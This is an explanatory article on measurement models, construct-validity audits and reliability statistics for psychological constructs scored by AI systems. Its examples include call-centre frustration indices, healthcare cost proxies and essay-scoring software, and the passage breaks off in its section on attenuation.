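# Measurement modelling and construct-validity audits for psychological constructs in AI systems

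## What is a psychological construct, and how does it become a variable in an AI system?

A psychological construct is an attribute that a theory names and nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, frustration or trustworthiness. Psychologists infer constructs from what they can observe, such as questionnaire answers or behaviour during a test. Many AI systems now do something similar. They take in speech, text, clicks or records and output a number labelled with a construct's name, and people act on that number. Measurement modelling means stating what the named attribute is and how the number is supposed to depend on it. A construct-validity audit is a documented examination of whether the number measures what its makers say it does, well enough for its stated use.

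Call centres are a simple example. PhoneFlow, a vendor of AI phone answering, advertises software that sorts every caller message into one of seven emotions and rates how negative or positive it is. The software also keeps a running "frustration index" during the call, as a percentage. When the index crosses a threshold, the system offers to connect the caller to a human. Dialpad, which sells contact-centre software, suggests that managers can also use sentiment scores to review trends for each agent and find out who may need coaching.

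Suppose a manager sees a frustration score of 72% for a call. The score could measure how the caller feels, how the caller sounds to a stranger, or how negative the caller's words are. If the manager sorts the scores by employee, she is also using them to judge how well each employee handles people. These can easily differ. A caller can be furious about a bill but polite to the employee, and an employee who gets all the billing complaints will have frustrated callers however good he is.

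In *Acoustic and linguistic representations for speech continuous emotion recognition*, Macary, Tahon and colleagues (2023) produced such a number by training neural networks on AlloSat, a collection of 303 real calls to French-language call centres. Three annotators listened to the callers' side of the calls and rated it continuously from frustration to satisfaction, with one value every quarter of a second. The researchers averaged the three ratings and trained the networks to reproduce the average. On unseen calls, the best network using only the transcript reached an agreement of 0.92 with that average (1 would be perfect), and the best one using only the sound reached 0.81. The output is therefore a prediction of three strangers' average impression, and the transcript predicted it better than the sound did. The ratings did not include the callers' own account of how they felt. The researchers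 themselves had doubts about the average, remarking that "averaged values have no perceptive reality, but individual values do".

### The basic vocabulary

In this example, frustration is the construct. Its indicators are the observed variables that researchers take as signs of it, such as negations, repeated words or a change of pitch. A proxy is an observable quantity that someone uses in place of the construct. For example, a company might count hang-ups and call the count frustration. An instrument is a procedure that produces measurements. The rating axis, the three listeners and the averaging rule together make one instrument, and the trained network is another. Operationalisation means turning a definition into such a procedure. The label is the value a model learns to predict, which here is the listeners' average.

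A score is reliable if it stays the same when only irrelevant conditions change, such as the day or the listener. It is valid to the degree that evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of it.

Developers usually test a model by comparing its output with labels, but the labels are measurements too. Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Work on AI tends to drop the restriction to people. The glossary of *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), for example, applies the term to any abstract variable that researchers define for scientific purposes and measure through several indicators. Psychologists had usually validated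 a test by correlating it with a criterion, an outside measure that everyone trusted. Cronbach and Meehl asked what to do when no criterion deserves that trust. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a test drawing are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient counts no dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the disagreement does not show which measure is wrong. The same problem arises when a model disagrees with the three listeners of AlloSat.

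Cronbach and Meehl's remedy was to gather many kinds of evidence and ask whether a theory of the construct could account for all of it. Samuel Messick, most famously in a 1989 handbook chapter, widened the idea by arguing that judging a score's validity includes considering the consequences of using it. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought this tradition to computing in *Measurement and Fairness*. Their central thesis is that many of the harms researchers discuss as fairness problems result directly from mismatches between a construct and its operationalisation. They argue that computer scientists tend to treat the two as the same thing and mainly check whether a model predicts well on new data, which hides the mismatch. Their worked examples, which include scores for teachers, defendants and patients, are each persuasive, but they cannot show what share of all such harms arises this way.

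### From concept to number in four levels

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) sets out where a mismatch can arise. It adapts a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, and its running example is the amount of text demeaning social groups in a language model's output.

The top level is the background concept, which covers all the meanings that people attach to a term, in this case every social group and every notion of what it is to demean one. The next level is the systematised concept, an explicit definition that also explains how the concept connects to things one can observe. A dictionary-style sentence about "offensive associations" is too loose for this. Wallach and colleagues pick particular groups and draw on linguistic research to list patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern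 becomes an indicator, a count of its occurrences, and the definition also states that the counts add up to the total. The third level is the instruments. Someone has to find the patterns, perhaps sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers, and they need written guidelines, training and a procedure for combining their answers. The lowest level is the measurements, the numbers people get by applying the instruments to a sample of text. Wallach and colleagues want people to question both the definition and the instruments before using the measurements, and to go back up the levels if something is wrong.

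Speech research shows how many choices there are at the second level, even for something as ordinary as customer dissatisfaction. AlloSat uses a single axis from frustration to satisfaction. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) explicitly defined satisfaction for annotators as pleasure or displeasure with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and separated it from valence, the speaker's general positiveness. A user who is cheerful about a coming holiday but fed up with Alexa would score high on valence and low on satisfaction. In *End-to-End Continuous Speech Emotion Recognition in Real-life Customer Service Call Center Conversations* (2023), annotators rated dimensions of emotion after reading a guideline on emotion theories. The call-centre recordings in *Classification of Emotions and Evaluation of Customer Satisfaction from Speech* (2021)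 are labelled for customers' satisfaction with the service but not for specific emotions. A dashboard headed "customer mood" could use any of these measures, and a manager could not tell from the heading which one it used.

### What a skipped definition costs

Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Their example is StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both give a high-level definition of a stereotype and then rely on crowdworkers, who must decide for themselves questions such as whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts. Different workers may decide differently, and the resulting score combines their differing judgements.

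The jump also makes the definition harder to challenge. A disabled reader of a written list of demeaning patterns can object that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational", but few people outside machine learning can object to a definition that exists only inside a classifier. And without a written definition, when two instruments disagree, nobody can tell whether one is faulty or they measure different things.

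Researchers often skip the step of defining the construct. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the AI benchmarks examined used a contested definition or none, and a little under half reported no evidence or argument for their validity. One reason is that a good definition takes reading, argument and help from subject experts. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested whether a language model could do some of this work. They had OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, write structured definitions of "digital empathy" and of hate-based rhetoric, once from a single prompt and once through a simulated panel of experts, and compared these with definitions reconstructed from published papers.

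Their most telling result is that different definitions of the same word can produce labels that only weakly predict each other. They labelled the same texts under two definitions and measured how much one set of labels reduced uncertainty about the other. For digital empathy, the reduction was 28 to 32% between the two AI-written definitions, but only 12 to 17% when one of the pair was the published definition. If two teams define "empathy" differently, one team's findings about a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to the other's.

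The AI-drafted definitions were uneven. One defined a reference to race or ethnicity as a reference to a group by race and ethnicity, and another reduced emotional support to a search for phrases like "here for you". One expert rated the single-prompt definition of empathy 4 out of 5 for clarity and the panel's version 1 out of 5. Only two experts took part, both of them co-authors, and the study did not test whether better definitions lead to better labels. A stronger model might well write more consistent drafts, but researchers would still have to choose among them. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) makes the same point about economics, where AI makes operationalisations easy to produce but researchers still need theory and knowledge of the setting to tell which one answers their question.

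A serious practical objection to this advice is that hardly anyone works from the top down. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they started from whatever data they had, tried one target, then stepped back and tried another. They considered validity but were flexible about it. One would accept an imperfect measure because the application was not "high stakes". They were stricter about predictive performance. Another participant used a fixed cut-off on a standard accuracy measure to decide whether a project went ahead. A third, who built an essay-scoring tool, had adopted the field's usual metric and found that the more accurate model never awarded the top mark of six. Some students would not accept this and submitted an essay thirty times or more.

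The interviews covered only fifteen people, recruited through the researchers' own networks, so they cannot show how common these habits are. They do suggest that teams will often not follow a rule of "define first, collect data afterwards". Wallach and colleagues expect designers to revise a definition when cost or feasibility requires it, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A team that chooses its target late can still write down how it defines that target.

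### Label, input and objective

A construct can enter an AI system at three points, and a mismatch does different damage at each.

A variable used as a label determines what the model learns. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that American healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes are meant for patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict the cost of care. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. When Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, Black patients made up only 18% of those it selected, and predicting cost more accurately would not have helped.

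A construct can also be an input feature. COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending for American courts, combines measures of constructs such as criminal associates and drug involvement, which its makers derive from official records and interviews. Its label is a new arrest, a proxy for crime. Errors in inputs are harder to notice because the output carries only the name of the final score. A manager who ranks agents for coaching by their callers' frustration is also using a construct as an input.

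Finally, a construct can be the quantity that a system or organisation tries to raise or lower. A familiar example is a recommender system that maximises clicks as a proxy for interest. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar case in US school districts, which scored teachers by changes in their pupils' test results and used the scores in decisions about jobs and funding. Schools then manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test. Trying to raise or lower a proxy in this way can weaken its connection with the construct. If a company tuned an automated phone agent to lower the frustration index, the agent might learn to solve problems faster, or it might learn to steer callers towards phrases that the network scores as calm.

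The same number can serve in all three roles in turn. Evidence that supports using it in one role does not justify using it in the others, so Wallach and colleagues want people to re-examine validity whenever an instrument is put to a new use.

### Disputes about definitions and disputes about measurement

Some constructs have several meanings that depend on context and sometimes conflict, with no neutral way to choose between them. Jacobs and Wallach use a term from philosophy for these, essentially contested constructs, and their main example is fairness. Angwin and colleagues reported that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that among defendants scored as high risk, Black and white defendants reoffended at the same rate. Both statements could be true of the same data. Other researchers then proved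 that a system of this kind cannot equalise both rates across groups when the groups' overall rates of reoffending differ.

More data would not have settled that argument, because the parties meant different things by "fair". Jacobs and Wallach see it as a dispute about values conducted in mathematical terms, which made it hard for the people most affected to take part. In a dispute about measurement, the parties accept the same definition but disagree about whether the instrument follows it. For example, a company has to choose whether to define frustration as something a caller feels or something a caller displays. A well-designed test can answer the measurement question of whether a classifier mistakes a regional accent for irritation.

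In some research traditions, a measure is not considered valid until the field agrees on one meaning of the construct being measured. Jacobs and Wallach think this is impractical because people will keep measuring contested constructs. They ask only that people state which meaning they have adopted.

The line between the two kinds of dispute can shift over time. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which began as a matter of how hot things felt. People first accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. It then proved more consistent than touch, and a physical theory eventually explained why. People now trust the thermometer over touch, so measurement has changed the concept of temperature. Frustration has no comparably strong theory, and when a caller's words and voice suggest different levels of frustration, the designers have to decide which the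 score should follow.

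## How does a measurement model connect the score to the construct?

After designers decide what a frustration score should track, they still have to state how the score depends on it. A measurement model does this with an equation that expresses the observed score in terms of a latent variable, which represents the construct, and an error term. Writing the equation makes assumptions explicit, and people can then test some of them against data.

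The simplest version is:

observed score = true value + error

Jacobs and Wallach introduce measurement models with the example of height. Someone who measures a friend with a ruler may hold it at an angle or misread the marks, so each reading is slightly off. If the errors average zero, the mean approaches the friend's real height as the number of readings grows. The researchers who averaged three listeners' ratings of each French call relied on the same idea. Even height needs a definition first, because someone has to decide whether hair and shoes count.

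Averaging removes only random error. If the ruler has lost its first centimetre, averaging a thousand readings will still give the wrong height. Likewise, if three listeners all mistake a regional accent for irritation, thirty similar listeners probably will too.

### Errors that depend on the group

Errors can also differ between groups of people. Jacobs and Wallach's example is the height that people give on dating websites. Toma, Hancock and Ellison (2008), in *Separating Fact From Fiction*, invited 40 men and 40 women with online dating profiles to a laboratory and measured them without shoes. On average, the men had overstated their height by a little over half an inch and the women by less than a fifth of an inch. The women had understated their weight more than the men had, by about eight and a half pounds compared with two or three.

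Jacobs and Wallach add that men are more likely than women to overstate their height, but the study by Toma and colleagues does not establish this. About 55% of the men and 42% of the women gave a height that was more than half an inch off, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Men and women did differ reliably in the average size of the error.

Anyone who used these profiles to compare men's and women's heights would overestimate the gap, and collecting more profiles would not correct the error. Toma and colleagues could discover it because they had a tape measure. Researchers have no such direct measure of frustration or anxiety, so they have to look for these errors by comparing several imperfect indicators.

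### The one-factor model

The usual tool for this is the one-factor model, in which a single latent variable lies behind several indicators. Each indicator has its own equation:

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

Suppose a questionnaire on anxiety asks people to rate their restlessness from 0 to 10. Anxiety has no natural unit, so researchers commonly set its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The intercept is then the expected score of a person with average anxiety, and the loading is how much the expected score rises when anxiety rises by one unit. If the intercept is 3 and the loading is 1.5, a woman two units above average has an expected score of 6. If she answers 7, the extra point is error, which covers everything else that affects her answer, such as coffee or a misread question.

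The intercept and loading also allow indicators on different scales to measure the same construct. Heart rate, for example, might have an intercept of 70 beats per minute and a loading of 5.

Researchers cannot observe anyone's anxiety directly, so they estimate these quantities from the way the indicators vary together. They usually assume that the errors of different indicators are unrelated. Under that assumption, restlessness and poor sleep are correlated only because anxiety causes both, and the covariance of two indicators (a measure of how much they vary together) equals the product of their loadings. Three indicators have three covariances between them, which is just enough to work out three loadings. With one indicator, researchers know only how much the scores vary in total, not how much of that variation comes from anxiety and how much from other causes, such as coffee.

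### Reflective and formative models

The one-factor model suits a construct that causes its indicators, as anxiety causes restlessness. Methodologists call this a reflective model. In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct or bring it about. Socioeconomic status is the standard example, with income and education among its indicators. A pay rise improves a person's socioeconomic status without changing her education. If status caused both income and education, we might expect her education to rise too.

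Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, writes the formative model as an equation with the construct on the left:

construct = weighted sum of indicators + remainder

The remainder stands for causes that the researchers left out. If they drop it and define the score as the weighted sum, the result is a composite, such as the previous section's measure of demeaning text, which adds up counts of different patterns.

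The choice of model determines which tests make sense. Reflective indicators should correlate because they share a cause. If restlessness is unrelated to every other sign of anxiety, researchers have a reason to drop the question about it, and the remaining questions still measure anxiety. Formative indicators such as income and education do not have to correlate, since a person with a doctorate may be poor. Dropping education because it correlates weakly with income would change what the score means. Kruasom therefore rejects internal consistency, a form of reliability based on how well the items agree, as a criterion for formative measures. More relevant questions are whether the indicators cover the whole construct, whether any duplicate each other, and how much the results change when researchers leave one out.

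*Studying Socioeconomic Status* (Antonoplis, 2022) shows how treating such indicators as interchangeable can lead to contradictory conclusions. It found 147 different ways of measuring socioeconomic status in 152 psychology articles from 2000 to 2019, and about four-fifths of the articles did not define the term. In the 2016 US presidential election, Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, while more educated Americans were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton, so a researcher could report that high status helped either candidate, depending on the indicator. Antonoplis concludes that psychologists should stop measuring a single overall status and study the separate conditions instead. That may be too drastic for some purposes, but a developer can easily follow the advice by entering income and education into a model separately, under their own names.

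Good statistical fit does not show which model is right. Kruasom points out that indicators can correlate because they affect one another directly. For example, if poor sleep causes tiredness, which causes poor concentration, the three would correlate much as they would if anxiety caused them all. Researchers have to argue for the causal direction from what they know about the construct.

### Measurement invariance

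An intercept or a loading can differ between groups, as the dating profiles suggest. A score has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the construct have the same expected score, whatever their group. The groups can still have different average scores, since one group may really be more anxious than the other.

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe a series of levels, each of which permits more comparisons than the one before:

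| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: the same indicators belong to the same construct | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | How the construct relates to other variables, such as age |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | These relationships and the groups' average levels of the construct |

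Psychometricians call it differential item functioning when a single indicator works differently in different groups. For example, members of one group might think it impolite to complain, and so rate their restlessness lower than equally anxious people in another group. If the gap is half a point at every level of anxiety, the intercepts differ and the differential functioning is uniform. If the gap widens as anxiety rises, the loadings differ and the differential functioning is non-uniform.

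To test for invariance, researchers first fit the same structure in every group and let the loadings and intercepts differ between groups. They then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and check how much worse the model fits at each step. They commonly accept a drop of up to about 0.01 in the comparative fit index, which has a best possible value of 1.

Survey data rarely show equal loadings and intercepts for every indicator. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a fallback called partial invariance, which requires this equality for at least two indicators and lets the others differ. A few studies found that two were not enough, but a detailed simulation from 2019 found that partial invariance was sufficient under various conditions.

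### How a small shift changes who is selected

Suppose an app offers counselling to anyone whose anxiety score is above 1.5. It has users in two equally anxious groups, A and B. In both groups, anxiety follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The loading is 1, and the error variance is 0.25.

In group A the intercept is 0, so the mean score is 0. The variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the standard deviation is about 1.12. The cut-off is 1.34 standard deviations above the mean, and about 9.0% of the group score above the cut-off.

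In group B the intercept is 0.5 lower, so the cut-off is 2.0 points (1.79 standard deviations) above the group's mean, and about 3.7% of members score higher. The app offers counselling to members of B at about two-fifths of the rate for A, although the groups are equally anxious. A person whose anxiety is exactly 1.5 has a 50% chance of an offer in group A and about a 16% chance in group B.

The shift is less than half a standard deviation, so the two groups' scores overlap a lot. It still greatly changes the proportion of people beyond the cut-off, because the cut-off is far from the average, where few people score.

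Equal intercepts and loadings would not guarantee equal selection rates either. If both groups had an intercept of 0 but the error variance in B were 1 instead of 0.25, about 14.4% of B would score above the cut-off, many of them because of error. Leitgöb and colleagues mention a further level, strict invariance, which also requires equal error variances. They note that most applied studies do not test it, because researchers do not need it to compare averages. Strict invariance does matter, however, when an AI system uses a cut-off to make decisions.

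### Why accuracy does not reveal the shift

A developer would probably check the app's score against a label, such as clinicians' ratings of anxiety. Suppose the clinicians also underrate group B by 0.5, and their ratings otherwise have the same loading and error variance as the score, with independent errors. The score and rating then have a correlation of 0.80 and an average difference of zero in both groups, so by these measures the score works equally well for both.

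A closer check could even mislead the developer. Among people with the same score, members of B would receive ratings 0.1 lower than members of A. A developer who trusted the ratings would conclude that the score slightly overstates anxiety in group B, when it understates it by 0.5. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparison with poorly validated measures can create "a false sense of security". They observe that COMPAS, an American tool for scoring defendants, would probably produce similar results to other tools that also use arrests as a proxy for crime.

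More data on the app's score alone would not help. The average score in a group equals the intercept plus the loading times the group's average anxiety. An average of −0.5 in group B could therefore mean that the intercept is 0.5 too low, or that members of B really are 0.5 less anxious on average. Both explanations predict the same distribution of scores, with 3.7% passing the cut-off.

Additional indicators can help distinguish the two explanations. If members of B were less anxious, they would score lower on every indicator of anxiety, in proportion to its loading. If they score lower only on the restlessness question, that question is more likely to be faulty. With just two indicators, however, if only one differs between the groups, researchers cannot tell which is faulty. And if every indicator has the same fault, the result looks like a real difference between the groups.

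### Correcting predictors and targets

Some researchers have used measurement models to repair prediction systems as well as to test them. They used structural equation models, which combine measurement models with equations that relate the latent variables to other variables. They tried this approach on the American patient-selection software from the previous section, which predicted healthcare costs as a proxy for need.

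Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, treated health as a latent variable with eight indicators: two measures of cost, the number of chronic conditions, and five clinical measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol. They then compared how many chronic conditions Black and white patients had at the same score, for each of three risk scores. With a score that predicted costs, white patients had 0.96 fewer conditions than Black patients. A standard fairness correction, which removed the direct effect of race on predicted costs, reduced the gap to 0.58. A score that predicted latent health, with the same correction, reduced it to 0.05, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

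The improvement is large, but the test was not fully independent because the number of chronic conditions was one of the indicators of latent health. Boeschoten and colleagues also measured differential item functioning and found that, at the same level of modelled health, white patients' care cost about 22% more than Black patients' care.

*Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness* (Kraus and Kern, 2024) extended the approach to the predictors. Past costs help to predict future health, but they too are an imperfect measurement. The paper compared two ways of turning several cost variables into one latent score. A group-overarching model uses the same intercepts and loadings for everyone, so any difference between the groups remains in the scores. A group-specific model estimates them separately for each group and puts each group on its own scale, which removes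 differences between the groups' averages. Kraus and Kern note that psychometricians recommend group-specific scores for making decisions.

The researchers began with simulations, in which they knew the truth. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 people, and they varied in 61 steps how strongly race was related to costs, starting from no relationship. They built both kinds of latent score for costs and for health, and predicted health with lasso regression, a method that drops predictors that contribute little. They then checked calibration, which here means that Black and white people with the same risk score have the same value on a health indicator.

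With group-specific cost scores, calibration worsened as the difference in costs between the groups grew. Using group-overarching scores for both costs and health removed most of the miscalibration, whether or not the measure of health included a cost indicator. In a second simulation, with 244 datasets, prediction errors grew with the group difference when the researchers used group-specific cost scores, but not when they used group-overarching scores. With the group-specific scores, the errors grew most for Black people when Black people were a minority of about 15%.

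The results on real records were much less clear. Kraus and Kern used the same data as Boeschoten and colleagues, with about 48,000 observations, and measured health by six indicators that did not include costs. The group-overarching approach gave good calibration for three of them: the number of chronic diseases, cholesterol and kidney function. But at the same risk score, Black patients had higher blood sugar and blood pressure, and the groups differed on anaemia. Kraus and Kern say that the approach removed most of the miscalibration, which is a generous description of good calibration on three of six indicators. Switching to group-specific cost scores barely changed the mean squared error, which rose from 1.005 to 1.008 for Black patients and from 0.5751 to 0.5755 for white patients. With either kind of score, the error was about 75% larger for Black patients than for white patients.

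The simulations' design also favoured group-overarching models. Kraus and Kern generated every indicator with the same loading and intercept rule for both groups, so measurement invariance held by construction and all the differences in costs were real. A model that erases real differences will predict worse. In the counselling app, by contrast, the groups are equally anxious and the difference in scores comes entirely from the instrument, so putting each group on its own scale would give the right answer, whereas a common scale would preserve the error. The simulations therefore cannot show that group-overarching models are better in general. Kraus and Kern say that the choice depends heavily on context and that researchers should not base it on statistical fit alone. In their data the two cost models fitted almost equally well, with comparative fit indices of 0.83 and 0.82.

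Under partial invariance, researchers hold some indicators equal across groups and let the suspect ones differ, so they still have to decide which indicators to trust. Boeschoten and colleagues let costs differ in this way and found that doing so was not needed to make the risk scores fairer.

Any such correction also assumes that the model describes the construct correctly. Boeschoten and colleagues assumed that health is a common cause of all eight indicators, that the relationships are linear, and that the indicators are otherwise unrelated. The last assumption is doubtful, because diabetes can damage the kidneys, and both conditions raise costs. Kidney disease is also arguably part of poor health rather than an effect of it, which would call for a formative model.

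The hardest assumption to check is that the indicators do not all share the same fault. Patients with poor access to care see doctors less often, so they may have fewer recorded diagnoses, fewer laboratory tests and lower costs. If all these indicators understate their illness, a measurement model will overestimate their health. To detect the error, researchers would need an indicator that does not depend on access to care, such as a health examination given to a random sample of patients.

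## How is the reliability of a score tested?

In the counselling app of the previous section, anxiety had a variance of 1 and error added another 0.25. Real differences in anxiety therefore made up 1 / 1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores within each group. This share is the score's reliability. Classical test theory, the traditional statistical account of testing, treats every observed score as a true score plus an error, and defines

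reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

A person's true score is the average they would get over endless repeated measurements. Since nobody can measure endlessly, researchers measure the same people at least twice, change something that should not matter, and see how closely the results agree. If both measurements have the same true scores and equally large, unrelated errors, the correlation between them equals the reliability. This is why the app's score and the clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.80.

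### What each method varies

Psychometricians call each condition of measurement a facet. Reliability is always relative to some facet, which researchers vary while holding the others constant (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022, *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*).

| Method | What stays the same | What changes | Usual coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
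| Test-retest | People and questions | Time | Correlation or intraclass correlation |
| Parallel forms | People and construct | The set of questions | Correlation |
| Internal consistency | People and sitting | Questions within one test | Cronbach's alpha or omega |
| Agreement between raters | Material and guidelines | Raters | Kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or intraclass correlation |

Test-retest reliability depends on the time between tests. If people retake an anxiety questionnaire the next day, they may remember their answers. If they retake it a year later, their anxiety may have changed, and the calculation would count that change as error. Parallel forms reduce the memory problem, but they require two sets of questions that measure the same thing equally well.

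Internal consistency needs only one sitting. For a test with k questions, Cronbach's alpha is

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

If the questions are unrelated, the variance of the total is just the sum of their variances, and alpha is 0. Alpha rises as the questions vary together more. It equals the reliability only if every question has the same loading and the errors are unrelated. Omega drops the requirement of equal loadings and takes them from the one-factor model:

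omega = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances)

Suppose three questions have loadings of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and each has an error variance of 1. Omega is 9 / 12 = 0.75, while alpha is only 0.69. Neither coefficient shows whether people would give the same answers next week. A developer can also raise both by asking nearly the same question three times.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much adding questions or raters improves reliability. If one measurement has reliability r, the average of k equally good ones has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For example, if one listener's rating has a reliability of 0.50, the average of three listeners' ratings has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of nine has a reliability of 0.90.

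### Agreement between raters

When raters sort material into categories, the simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this can be misleading when one category is rare. Suppose two listeners each mark 10% of calls as frustrated and agree on 90% of all calls. If they had marked calls at random, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

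kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. When one listener marks a call as frustrated, the other agrees only half the time.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who both label every item. Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can weight large disagreements on a scale more heavily than small ones.

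For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. It has several versions, and some of them, like an ordinary correlation, ignore a constant gap between raters. Suppose one listener rates five calls 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a harsher listener rates them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The ordinary correlation and the version of the intraclass correlation that measures consistency are both 1. The version that measures absolute agreement counts the two-point gap as error and comes to 0.56. The gap is harmless if a manager only wants to rank the calls, but it matters if the software transfers every call rated 5 or more to a supervisor, because the first listener would send one call and the second would send three.

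### Several facets at once

A score can vary with the day, the question and the rater all at the same time. Generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, replaces the single error term with one for each source of variation. For people who answer several questions marked by several raters, the coefficient for ranking people is

person variance / (person variance + person-by-question variance / number of questions + person-by-rater variance / number of raters + residual variance / (questions × raters))

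"Person-by-rater variance" means that raters disagree about particular people, rather than some raters being harsher or kinder to everyone. A second coefficient, called dependability, also counts overall harshness as error, so it suits decisions that use a cut-off. Researchers can put different numbers of questions and raters into the formulas to find out which change would make the score most reliable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) reports that person-by-task variance is typically large in tests that ask people to perform tasks, so people's results depend heavily on which tasks they get.

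Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, applied this method to software that marks essays, treating the software's design as a facet in place of the usual human raters. Gui combined six language networks with four statistical methods for turning their output into a mark, to make 24 scoring systems trained on the same data. Each system marked two essays by each of 300 candidates for a Cambridge English exam.

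The systems hardly differed in overall harshness, which accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, but they disagreed about particular essays. Differences between candidates had a variance of 1.16, and the residual, which combines these disagreements with random error, had a variance of 1.27. Averaging over all 48 marks per candidate reduced the residual to 0.03, and dependability was 0.76. With a single system and two essays, the residual was 0.64 and the projected dependability only 0.43. Gui describes 0.43 as a conservative lower bound. It also applies to a system picked at random from the 24, some of which were poor, and a developer would presumably choose one of the better ones. Even so, a candidate's mark depended considerably on the developer's choice of system.

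The systems then marked essays by 78 candidates from the following year's exam. The coefficient for ranking was 0.77 in both years, but dependability fell from 0.76 to 0.53 because the marks shifted by an average of 1.64 points on a scale from 0 to 15, and the shift varied between systems. The sample is small, but it shows how software could keep ranking people consistently while a fixed pass mark no longer represented the same standard.

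### Why repeating the same answer is not enough

Many programs are deterministic, which means they give the same output whenever they receive the same file. Their test-retest correlation on identical files is 1, but this only shows that the computer repeats its calculations. Each of Gui's systems would give an essay the same mark every time, but different systems would give it different marks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) similarly points out that agreement between raters is undefined for AI benchmarks that use one fixed scoring rule, because there is no second rater.

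A useful test has to vary something that could change in practice but should not affect the score. For a frustration score, this could be the microphone, the transcription software, the point at which a recording is cut, or the version of the model. Rhea and colleagues found that one personality-prediction tool used in hiring often gave the same résumé different scores when it was submitted as a PDF and as plain text. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found in *Reliability without Validity* that language models acting as judges can give almost identical judgements on repeated runs and still favour whichever answer comes first.

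### How much reliability is enough?

The psychometricians Nunnally and Bernstein, whose thresholds Rhea and colleagues cite, consider a reliability of 0.80 appropriate for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, they treat 0.90 as the bare minimum and 0.95 as the desirable standard. The standard error of measurement translates these figures into points:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

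It is the typical distance between a person's observed score and true score. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, as many intelligence tests have, the thresholds mean the following:

| Reliability | Standard error | Range that holds about 95% of a person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.7 points | 13.1 points either side of the true score |
| 0.90 | 4.7 points | 9.3 points either side |
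| 0.95 | 3.4 points | 6.6 points either side |

Suppose two job applicants score 100 and 108 on a test with a reliability of 0.80 and a standard error of measurement of 6.7 points. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 6.7 × √2, or about 9.5 points, so the eight-point gap could easily be due to measurement error. Comparing groups requires less reliability because random errors partly cancel out in an average. Averaging 100 people's scores reduces the standard error of measurement from 6.7 points to 0.67.

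Reliability also depends on who takes the test. If an employer uses the same test only on shortlisted applicants, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error may still be 6.7 points, but the reliability falls to 0.55. A vendor's reliability figure from the general population can therefore be too high for the people a customer compares.

Thresholds for agreement between raters are less settled. Many researchers use Landis and Koch's scale, on which a kappa above 0.41 is "moderate" and one above 0.61 is "substantial". Caban objects that this scale has no special authority for AI evaluation and proposes a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80 when scores decide whether a system can be deployed, but that number is also a convention. It makes more sense to ask how many decisions would change if a different rater had done the scoring.

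### How error hides relationships

Random error also makes a score's correlations with other variables look weaker, which psychometricians call attenuation. If the errors are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

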